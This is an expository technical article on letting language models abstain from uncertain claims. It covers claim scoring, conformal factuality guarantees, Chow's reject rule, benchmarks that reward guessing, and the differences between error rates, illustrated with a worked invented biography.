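# Letting language models abstain on uncertain claims with guaranteed error rates

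## Answers as lists of claims, with a score for each

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. A biography written by one usually contains a dozen or more factual statements, most of them true and some invented, and the invented ones read as smoothly as the rest.

Abstention is an old remedy for unreliable predictors. The system gives no answer when the risk of a mistake is too high. Refusing to give a long answer discards its true statements along with the false ones, so researchers have applied abstention to individual statements instead. A program splits the answer into statements, a detector gives each one a score that should be higher the more likely the statement is to be true, and statements with low scores are removed. Since 2024, researchers have combined this filtering with conformal prediction, a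 statistical technique that puts provable limits on the errors of any predictive model. This lets a developer set in advance how often a filtered answer may contain a false statement.

In this approach, each claim in an answer gets its own score. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) defines a claim as a piece of content that makes sense and can be verified on its own, such as "X was born in Y". *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) argues against a single score for the whole answer because it cannot show which claims are wrong. Sentences are also a poor unit, since one wrong date makes an otherwise correct sentence wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had several models write 500 biographies each. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an automatic grader accepted 72% of the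 claims but only 46% of the sentences.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ilona Varga, an invented botanist. The model writes: "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian-born botanist who studied alpine mosses. She took her doctorate in Vienna, where her thesis won a gold medal." The table lists the five claims in this answer, each with a score and the verdict a fact-checker would reach.

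| Claim | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varga was a botanist | 0.95 | true |
| Varga was born in Hungary | 0.90 | true |
| Varga took her doctorate in Vienna | 0.74 | false (it was Budapest) |
| Varga studied alpine mosses | 0.66 | true |
| Varga's doctoral thesis won a gold medal | 0.30 | false |

When the system is in use nobody has the last column. The filter sees only the scores.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) built the pipeline that most later work follows. A model generates an answer, a splitter breaks it into claims, a detector scores each claim, a filter keeps the claims that score above a cut-off, and a merger rewrites those claims as prose. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, with different prompts, to generate, split and merge.

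With a cut-off of 0.70, the filter keeps three claims about Varga, including the false one about Vienna. At 0.80 it keeps two, and the user reads: "Ilona Varga was a botanist born in Hungary." This is correct, but it leaves out the true claim about alpine mosses. Any cut-off low enough to keep that claim also keeps the false one about Vienna, which has a higher score. Above 0.95 the filter removes every claim, so the system abstains completely.

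A filter of this kind only deletes claims. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, no choice of cut-off can supply what the user wanted to know if the model's answer left it out.

Merging the kept claims into prose is a weak spot, because the language model that rewrites them can add a new one, for instance by turning "born in Hungary" into "born in Budapest". *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects to the whole approach because this step brings back the risk of fabrication that the filter removed. Mohri and Hashimoto check each claim once instead of checking every possible merged text, a shortcut that assumes merging neither adds nor drops a claim. They suggest showing the list of kept claims beside the prose so that users can compare the two.

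### Where the scores come from

Detectors draw on four main kinds of evidence. The most common is agreement across repeated samples. The system puts the same question to the model several more times, with some randomness in the writing, and measures how many of the fresh answers support the claim. The idea is that a well-learned fact tends to recur while an invention changes from one attempt to the next. Mohri and Hashimoto drew five extra answers and had GPT-4 count the ones that contained the claim. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten and replaced the counting with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another. For a claim *c* and extra answers *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, one of their scores is the plain average

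score(*c*) = (1/*m*) × [P(*y*₁ implies *c*) + … + P(*y*ₘ implies *c*)].

If seven of ten fresh answers clearly state that Varga's doctorate was from Vienna, and the other three get an entailment probability of about 0.13, the claim scores 0.74. Agreement between answers can mislead, however, because a model that learned a mistake in training may repeat it consistently.

Stated confidence is simpler. The score is the number the model outputs when prompted for its confidence in the claim.

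Other detectors compare the claim with a source text, such as the Wikipedia page about the person. Chen and colleagues used entailment models to compare claims with a whole reference document and with each of its sentences. Under their strictest rule, a claim passes only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. These scores measure how well the source supports a claim, so errors and gaps in the source can make them wrong.

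The remaining kind of score uses the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on these activations to flag fabricated names, dates and citations. The simplest classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations at each word fragment and converts it to a probability. This method needs no extra samples and works as the model writes, but it requires access to the model's activations. It also scores word fragments and names rather than claims, and a high score means "probably fabricated". A claim filter would have to combine the scores into one per claim and reverse the scale.

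### Ranking and calibration

A score of 0.90 usually doesn't mean that a claim has a 90% chance of being true. An agreement score measures how much a model's answers repeat one another, so an error that appears in all ten of ten answers scores 1.0. A stated confidence is more text from the same model, so it can be wrong too.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the fraction of claims that are true, so that about 90% of claims scored 0.9 are true. A score *ranks* well if true claims tend to score higher than false ones, whatever the exact values. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Varga answer has three true claims and two false ones, which makes six pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in all of them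 except the mosses–Vienna pair, so the AUROC within that answer is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Scores can have either property without the other. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of assigning 30% confidence to every item. If 30% of the items are correct, the scores are nearly perfectly calibrated, but they don't rank the items at all. Conversely, squaring all five of Varga's scores gives roughly 0.90, 0.81, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.09. This leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but the squared scores can't all be calibrated if the original ones were.

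Squaring the scores doesn't change which claims the filter keeps either. A cut-off of 0.80 on the old scale becomes 0.64 on the new one, and the same two claims remain. This is why filtering can work with badly calibrated scores. However, the ranking must hold across questions as well as within one answer, because the same cut-off applies to both famous and obscure botanists.

Recent measurements show that scores can rank answers usefully even when they are far from the actual chances of being correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) compared the chances of success that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave with its results on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The probabilities were far too high, but they still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. One of Bouchard and colleagues' detectors is a more extreme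 case. It links claims to the sampled answers that support them and scores each claim by PageRank, a measure of how central a point is in a network. PageRank values over a whole network add up to one, so each is tiny whether the claim is true or not. The average gap between score and actual accuracy was above 0.6, yet on one set of science and geography answers this detector ranked claims at least as well as any other they tried (AUROC 0.67).

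The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy across models and settings. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band, at about 98% on average, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence in the same band and was right 94.8% of the time when the evidence was clean. When the evidence was buried, its confidence barely changed (93.5%), but its accuracy fell to 88.9%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, which suggests that greater accuracy does not ensure better calibration.

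### Calibration sets and exchangeability

The scores alone do not show where errors begin, so fixing the cut-off requires a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with answers whose claims have been labelled true or false. Despite its name, the set does not make the scores calibrated in the sense above, and does not need to. Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 questions from each of three sources: biographies, Google search queries and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd-workers. They accepted factual or subjective claims and rejected false or unverifiable ones. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to label the claims, and compared a sample of its labels with human ones.

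If the Varga question were in such a set, we could tell from the labels that 0.74 is the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from the answer, because a claim stays only if its score is above the cut-off. Each calibration question gives a number like this, and conformal prediction uses all of these numbers to set one cut-off for future questions.

Generalising from labelled questions to future ones requires assuming that the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, so every order of the same items is equally likely. For example, if three cards are dealt from a well-shuffled pack, the orders red, red, black and red, black, red each have a probability of about 12.7%. The cards are exchangeable but not independent, because each red card dealt leaves fewer reds in the pack. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*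 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that independent draws from one fixed source are also exchangeable, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than the independence that much of statistics assumes.

Suppose half of all days are wet, and each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. The sequence wet, wet, dry then has a probability of 4.5%, but wet, dry, wet has only 0.5%. Each day has the same overall chance of rain, but the probability of a sequence depends on its order, so the days, by contrast, are not exchangeable. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) states more generally that identical distributions are necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient.

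Exchangeability holds if a developer shuffles a large pool of user questions, labels the first few hundred for calibration, and then uses the model on the rest. A new question is then equally likely to have any rank when it and the calibration questions are ordered from easiest to hardest, which is why the developer can draw conclusions about it from the labelled questions. The assumption fails if the developer calibrates on biographies of celebrities but users ask about little-known botanists, or if the labelled questions all date from January and users are asking about other things by June. It also fails, less visibly, if the developer has tuned the detector on the calibration questions, because the detector's scores will then look better on those questions than on new ones.

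The exchangeable units are whole questions, each with its answer and all its claims. Individual claims are not exchangeable, because those about Varga, for example, come from the same answer and may well be wrong together.

### What a guarantee adds to a cut-off chosen by eye

A developer could instead look at some scored answers and choose a cut-off of 0.70 because it seems about right. Even rough filtering helps. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. But that 0.90 was measured on one batch of answers and doesn't guarantee any limit on the errors in the next batch. If a developer tries nine cut-offs and keeps the one with the best result, that result is also probably partly luck.

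In conformal prediction, the developer first chooses a target error rate α, say 0.1. The procedure then returns a score cut-off that gives a new filtered answer at most a 0.1 probability of containing any false claim, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions and that merging the remaining claims adds no new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal guarantees of this type hold for small samples and for any score, however poor.

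The guarantee holds even when the scores are useless, such as the random numbers Mohri and Hashimoto tried for comparison. The calibration procedure raises the cut-off until enough of the false claims are removed, and with random scores this removes most of the true ones too. The guarantee comes from this procedure, so the detector only affects how much text is left to read.

The 10% is also an average over the questions that might come up and the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so it does not apply to the Varga answer in particular. If the model is bad at questions about Hungarian botanists, its answers about them can go wrong far more than 10% of the time, as long as answers about other people go wrong rarely enough to bring the average down to 10%.

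## When leaving a claim out is better than stating it

Raising the cut-off removes true claims along with false ones, so where to set it depends on how much worse a false claim is than a missing one. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognise characters. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it as unreadable, and researchers in the field that grew out of Chow's work still use the term "reject option".

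### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average cost of giving it is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

Abstaining always incurs a loss of *d*, so answering is better when its expected loss, 1 − *p*, is less than *d*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *d*. When *p* = 1 − *d*, the two choices have the same expected loss.

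How confident the system must be before stating a claim depends only on *d*, the harm of leaving the claim out divided by the harm of getting it wrong. If stating a wrong drug dose does fifty times as much harm as stating none, *d* is 1/50, and the system should state a dose only when the dose is more than 98% likely to be right.

The rule also requires only knowing which side of the threshold *p* is on. With *d* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

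Suppose the scores in the Varga biography were true probabilities. At *d* = 0.2, the rule keeps the claims that Varga was a botanist (0.95) and was born in Hungary (0.90), and drops the other three. The expected loss is 0.05 + 0.10 for the two stated claims plus 3 × 0.2 for the omissions, or 0.75 in total. The expected loss would be 1.45 if all five claims were stated and 1 if none were.

### Choosing a target instead of a cost

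Often nobody can say what *d* is. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that errors and abstentions may not be measured in the same units. For example, an error might harm a patient, while an abstention takes up a doctor's time.

A developer can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk, meaning the error rate among the questions the system answers, and look for the rule with the highest answer rate. Tadeusz Pietraszek proposed this version in 2005. The developer can also fix the lowest acceptable answer rate and look for the rule with the lowest selective risk.

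Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule for both versions has the same form as Chow's. It answers when the *conditional risk*, the expected cost of answering a given question, is below a threshold, and abstains when it is above. If every error costs 1, the conditional risk is 1 − *p*. For questions exactly at the threshold, the rule may have to choose at random whether to answer.

A threshold on conditional risk is best because any rule that doesn't answer the safest questions first can be improved. Suppose a rule answers a question with a conditional risk of 0.3 but abstains on an equally common question with a risk of 0.2. Answering the second question instead of the first lowers the selective risk without changing the answer rate.

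The threshold usually differs from the target. Suppose a system meets five kinds of question equally often and answers them correctly with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.30. The developer wants a selective risk of at most 0.1. Answering only the two safest kinds gives a selective risk of (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075, which is below the limit. Adding the third kind raises it to (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.26)/3, or about 0.137, which is too high. The best rule answers the third kind about 31% of the time, which brings the selective risk to 0.1 and the answer rate to 46%.

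The threshold in this example is a conditional risk of 0.26. It can be this far above the target because the target limits the average risk, and the safe answers lower that average. A user who gets an answer to the third kind of question therefore faces a 26% chance of error, even though the system's selective risk is 10%. Chow's rule would set the same threshold if the penalty for abstaining were 0.26, so by choosing the target, the developer has in effect chosen that penalty.

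Franc and colleagues also showed that the rule works with any score that ranks the questions in the same order as the conditional risk, as long as the developer adjusts the threshold to match.

Placing the cut-off is easy when the target is an answer rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which sets the cut-off at a percentile of the scores on a separate set of examples. If the model should answer 80% of questions, the developer uses the 20th percentile, without needing to check whether the answers are right. A target for selective risk requires labelled answers, and the developer needs further statistics to prove that a cut-off chosen on a limited number of them will meet the target on new questions.

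### The risk–coverage curve

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this subject "selective classification" and describes its central problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage (the answer rate). The risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off for one model and one detector, with a point for every possible cut-off.

A tester computes it by sorting labelled examples from the highest score to the lowest, then going down the list and recording the error rate among the examples so far. The table shows the results for the five Varga claims, with each claim treated as a separate case.

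| Claims kept | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| botanist | 0.2 | 0 |
| + born in Hungary | 0.4 | 0 |
| + doctorate in Vienna (false) | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| + alpine mosses | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| + gold medal (false) | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The risk falls at the fourth step because the detector ranked a true claim below a false one. A lower cut-off would have given the reader more claims and a smaller share of false ones.

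Averaging the last column gives the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a detector supports abstention. Here it is about 0.20. A perfect ranking of the same claims would give 0.13, and random rankings would average 0.40. Even a perfect detector can't reach zero if the model has made mistakes, because the curve ends at the model's error rate, which is two in five here.

No method for deciding when to abstain is clearly the best. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found that most differences between them were not statistically significant.

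### Several claims in one answer

A biography involves many of these decisions at once. The simplest case is a reader who values each claim separately. Suppose that a true claim is worth *v*, a false one does harm *h*, and an omitted one counts as zero. Stating the claim gains *p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *h* on average, which is positive when

*p* > *h*/(*v* + *h*).

Each claim then has its own threshold. An archivist who would travel to Vienna to look for Varga's thesis might judge the harm of that claim being false to be nine times the value of it being true, which sets its threshold at 0.9. For the claim about alpine mosses, harm and value might be equal, which sets its threshold at 0.5. If the scores are true probabilities, the mosses claim (0.66) stays and the Vienna claim (0.74) is left out, a result that no single cut-off could produce.

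Under this way of counting, the average value of an answer doesn't depend on whether its errors tend to occur together. The value is a sum over the answer's claims, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on one another.

Dependence does matter when one false claim spoils the whole answer. Suppose that an answer is worth the total value of its claims if all of them are true, and nothing otherwise. The claims already in the answer are worth *V* and have a probability *P* of all being true, so the answer is worth *P* × *V* on average. A further claim, independent of the others, is worth *v* and has a probability *p* of being true. With it, the average value becomes *P* × *p* × (*V* + *v*). Adding the claim pays when *p* × (*V* + *v*) > *V*, or

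*p* > *V*/(*V* + *v*).

*P* has cancelled out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how uncertain the rest of the answer is. It depends on how valuable the existing claims are relative to the new one. If all claims are equally valuable, a fifth claim needs a probability above 0.8, a tenth above 0.9, and a twentieth above 0.95. A long answer should therefore consist of safer claims than a short one. The threshold is lower for a claim that matters more to the reader. If a fifth claim is worth as much as the other four together, its threshold is only 0.5.

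If we again treat the scores for Varga as probabilities and the claims as independent and equally valuable, the best one-claim answer is worth 0.95 on average. The best two-claim answer is worth 1.71, three claims 1.90, four 1.67 and all five 0.63. Keeping three is best, even though they include the false claim about Vienna and the estimated chance that all three are true is only 63%.

This rule is lenient because it treats a spoiled answer as no worse than an empty one. If a spoiled answer also does harm *H*, the threshold rises to (*V* + *H*)/(*V* + *H* + *v*), as if the answer already contained extra claims worth *H*. If *H* equals the value of ten claims, the first claim needs a probability above 0.909 and the second above 0.917, so the answer keeps only "Varga was a botanist".

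When claims are not independent, *p* must be the probability that the new claim is true *given that all the other claims in the answer are true*. If Varga studied alpine mosses, she was almost certainly a botanist, so adding "botanist" to an answer that already mentions the mosses adds very little risk of error.

### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often state claims that these rules would omit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers test the models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance may still earn less than a fair answer containing invented details.

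On a right-or-wrong test, an abstention scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. In Chow's terms, abstaining is penalized as much as an error, so *d* is 1 and the threshold is 0.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing scores about 0.003 points more on average than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher on such tests than the one that admits when it is unsure, so developers who tune their models to do well on these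 tests are pushing them toward guessing.

Adding a search tool doesn't remove this incentive to guess, since the tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful. However, the argument only concerns what the tests reward, and doesn't establish how much of a model's guessing comes from this pressure rather than from other parts of its training.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to announce a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

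*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. An error costs 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*, on a different scale. At *t* = 0.75, guessing a random birthday loses 2.99 points on average.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the threshold openly and in having established benchmarks adopt it, instead of leaving the problem to specialised tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model is best for every penalty unless it is always right. Once the instructions state the threshold *t*, a model does best at any setting by answering only when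 its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the error rates.

### How often current models guess

Models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

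When GPT-6.2 Astra fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%, with both models at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October, is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Astra's rate is roughly fifteen times as high.

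A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, with 79% of questions answered correctly, and the best net score, 67. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. These figures imply that the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is weak, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon, at high effort, first on AA-Omniscience in late October.

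A high hallucination rate can be consistent with Chow's rule. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses on those 40, it can expect 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and because it never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%. If it abstains on all 40, the rate is 0%. The expected net score is 60 either way, because taking a point off for each error is the same as setting *t* to 0.5, which makes guessing at even odds no better or worse than abstaining. The hallucination rate reflects how readily a model guesses, but whether it guesses too readily depends on how bad an error is.

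Results from the benchmark's launch a year earlier show how much the ranking of models depends on the penalty for errors. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% but had a rate of 26%. About 49% of GPT-5's responses were therefore wrong, against 22% of Haiku's. With no penalty for errors, GPT-5 scores much higher. With a penalty of one point per error, Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. The two models tie at a penalty of roughly 0.83 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.45.

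Some mainstream rankings have begun to penalize guessing. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a version of its general index that bases 10% of the total on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on not hallucinating.

### Unknown probabilities and costs

All of these rules assume that the probabilities and losses are known. With a language model, the developer has a score instead of *p*, and treating the score as a probability can put the threshold in the wrong place. The GPT-5.6 Sol answers mentioned earlier had about 98% stated confidence and 82% accuracy. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, Chow's rule is to answer when *p* is above 0.9. A system that used the stated confidence as *p* would answer, and its average loss would be 0.18, nearly twice the loss from abstaining.

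The damage is greater when one false claim makes the whole answer unusable. Ten independent claims that are each 98% likely to be true have an 82% chance of all being true. If each claim is actually only 82% likely to be true, that chance falls to 14%.

Labelled examples can help estimate the probabilities, because they show how often claims above a given score are false. They don't show how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They settle for stated confidence targets, which may be somewhat arbitrary.

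The harm done by abstaining also depends on what happens next. Pugnana and colleagues describe a bank whose model passes doubtful loan applications to a human, so abstaining takes up some of a banker's time. When a filter deletes a claim from a biography, usually nobody reviews it, and the reader may not notice that anything is missing. With a hedge such as "possibly in Vienna", the reader would at least see the claim, but hedging is a third option with its own drawbacks.

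## Which error rate is being guaranteed

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a mistake can set a target error rate instead. But a target of 10% could mean that one answer in ten contains a mistake, or that one claim in ten is false, and a system can meet one of these targets while missing the other badly. Researchers use at least five different rates for filtered answers, and sometimes give two of them the same name.

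### Five rates for the same answers

Let *K* be the number of claims the filter keeps in an answer, and *V* the number of those that are false. The false-claim fraction *F* is *V*/*K*, or 0 if the filter keeps nothing. Suppose one filtered answer has 20 claims, 4 of them false, and another has one claim, which is true. The table shows the five rates for these two answers, and then for the same two plus two more from which the filter removed every claim.

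| Rate | Definition | Two answers | With two empty answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-error rate | P(*V* ≥ 1) | 50% | 25% |
| Expected false-claim fraction | average of *F* | 10% | 5% |
| Exceedance probability (limit 25%) | P(*F* > 0.25) | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled share of false claims | average *V* ÷ average *K* | 19% | 19% |
| Selective risk | P(*V* ≥ 1) ÷ P(*K* ≥ 1) | 50% | 50% |

The any-error rate is 50% because one of the two answers contains an error, and it would be the same whether that answer had 1 false claim or 20. The false-claim fractions are 20% and 0%, which average 10%. The pooled share is 4 false claims out of 21, so the long answer counts twenty times as much as the short one. The exceedance probability is the share of answers whose false-claim fraction is above a chosen limit. It is 0% with a limit of 25% and 50% with a limit of 10%. If each whole answer is treated as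 one case, selective risk is the any-error rate among answers that still contain at least one claim.

The two empty answers halve the any-error rate and the expected fraction, although users read the same text as before. The pooled share and the selective risk don't change.

Most of these rates come from multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with testing many hypotheses at once. An experiment in that field corresponds to a model's answer, and a reported finding corresponds to a kept claim. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) calls the first four the familywise error rate, the false discovery rate (FDR), the false discovery exceedance and the marginal FDR.

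Papers use the names of these error rates inconsistently. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, have a language model pick the better of two responses and abstain when it is unsure. They call the error rate among its accepted verdicts the FDR, but they define it as expected errors divided by expected acceptances, which is selective risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses FDR for a loss on the claims in medical answers. Part of the confusion may arise because, when no answer has more than one claim, the any-error rate equals the expected fraction and the pooled share equals the selective risk.

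The "false positive rate" that Chen and colleagues report is different again, because it divides the number of false claims kept by the number of false claims in the original answer. At a cut-off of 0.70, three claims are kept, including one of Varga's two false claims, so the false positive rate is 50% and the false-claim fraction is 33%.

The phrase "90% factuality" is easy to misread. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that the 90% is the probability that a whole filtered answer contains no errors, not the share of claims in each answer that must be true.

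### What one rate implies about another

The false-claim fraction is 0 in an error-free answer and at most 1 in any other, so its expected value can't be higher than the any-error rate. Guaranteeing an any-error rate of at most 10% therefore limits the expected fraction to 10%. The reverse doesn't hold. If every answer has 20 claims and exactly one is false, the expected fraction is 5% and the any-error rate is 100%.

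An expected false-claim fraction of 10% also allows some very bad answers. One answer in ten could be entirely false and the rest flawless, or up to a fifth of all answers could be half false. As many as 95% of answers could even exceed 10%, each with a false-claim fraction of 10.5%. Rosenblatt gives this weakness as the reason for the exceedance version, which limits how often the fraction may be too high.

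Mohri and Hashimoto let the developer choose a share *a* and prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least that share of an answer's kept claims is true. With *a* = 0.9 and α = 0.1, up to a tenth of answers could be entirely false and 10% of the claims in the rest could be false, so the expected fraction of false claims per answer could be as high as 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. In their experiments, tolerating some false claims in this way brought only small gains.

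A limit on either the any-error rate or the pooled share of false claims does not usefully limit the other. If nine answers each contain one true claim and a tenth contains 91 false claims, the any-error rate is 10% but the pooled share is 91%.

The rates also respond differently to the cut-off. Deleting a claim never introduces an error, so raising the cut-off cannot increase the any-error rate. It can increase the false-claim fraction, because deleting a true claim shrinks the denominator, as *IntroConformal* (2026) notes for models that describe images. In the Varga answer, dropping the true claim about mosses raised the fraction from 1/4 to 1/3. The two rates therefore need different calibration procedures.

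Another weakness of fractions is that they depend on how the splitter divides the text. Varga's unfiltered biography has two false claims out of five, or 40%. If the splitter had left the first sentence whole, the same text would have two false claims out of three, or 67%. Mohri and Hashimoto state their partial guarantee for lists of claims instead of finished prose because there is no agreed way to split an answer. A developer could also game the fraction by padding a biography with claims like "Varga was a person." Rosenblatt mentions that researchers can "cheat" on the FDR in the same way, by adding hypotheses that are sure to yield true findings. Such padding would not lower the any-error rate.

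### Why an empty answer counts as correct

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. Formally, they require every statement to imply the empty output. The proof depends on this because some answers consist entirely of false claims, and the only safe cut-off for them removes everything. If an empty answer counted as an error, these answers would have no safe cut-off. Multiple testing uses the same convention, so an experiment with no reported findings has no false findings.

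The convention does, however, change what the guarantee means for a reader. Errors occur only in non-empty answers, so

any-error rate = (share of non-empty answers) × (error rate among non-empty answers).

Suppose the any-error rate is 10% and 60% of answers are empty. Out of 1,000 questions, 400 get a non-empty answer, and 100 of those answers contain a false claim. The error rate among non-empty answers is therefore 0.10/0.40, or 25%. If the 10% is only an upper limit, the 25% is also an upper limit.

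When 90% of answers are empty, a 10% guarantee holds even if every remaining answer contains a false claim. A system could meet the guarantee without any detector, by blanking 90% of its answers at random and leaving the rest unchanged.

Rehman and Yeh encountered a milder version of this problem. They tested systems that search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The same language model wrote the answers and checked whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on questions people had typed into Google.

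| Target for error-free answers | Non-empty answers | Non-empty answers with every claim supported | Supported claims, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 87.1% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 88.0% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The system met its strictest target, with 96.4% of all answers counted as fully supported, but it did so by returning mostly empty answers, which count as supported. The non-empty answers were hardly better than at the 80% target, and the pooled share of supported claims was lower. These figures are rough because each test used 30 questions and left only about three non-empty answers.

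The newer GPT-6 Luna did better in a follow-up by Rehman and Yeh (2026), *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, which let the model decide when to search again. On the same kind of question, the share of non-empty answers with every claim supported rose from 65% without filtering to 78% at the 80% target and 89% at the 95% target, where only 17% of answers were non-empty. On trivia questions, 51% of answers were still non-empty at the 95% target and 96% of those were fully supported, so the convention hid very little there.

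### Counting only the answers given

The obvious alternative is to guarantee the selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a guarantee that applies to the particular rule that the developer ends up with. It holds with high probability over the labelled examples used to choose that rule. On a large image-recognition test, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering almost 60% of cases. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.)

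*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version that also averages over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. It divides the expected number of accepted errors by the expected number of accepted answers. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a lax cut-off, where the model answers 80% of questions and gets 30% of those answers wrong. The other half lead to a strict cut-off, where it answers 20% and gets 5% of those wrong. This rate is then (0.24 + 0.01)/(0.80 + 0.20), or 25%, whereas averaging the two error rates gives 17.5%.

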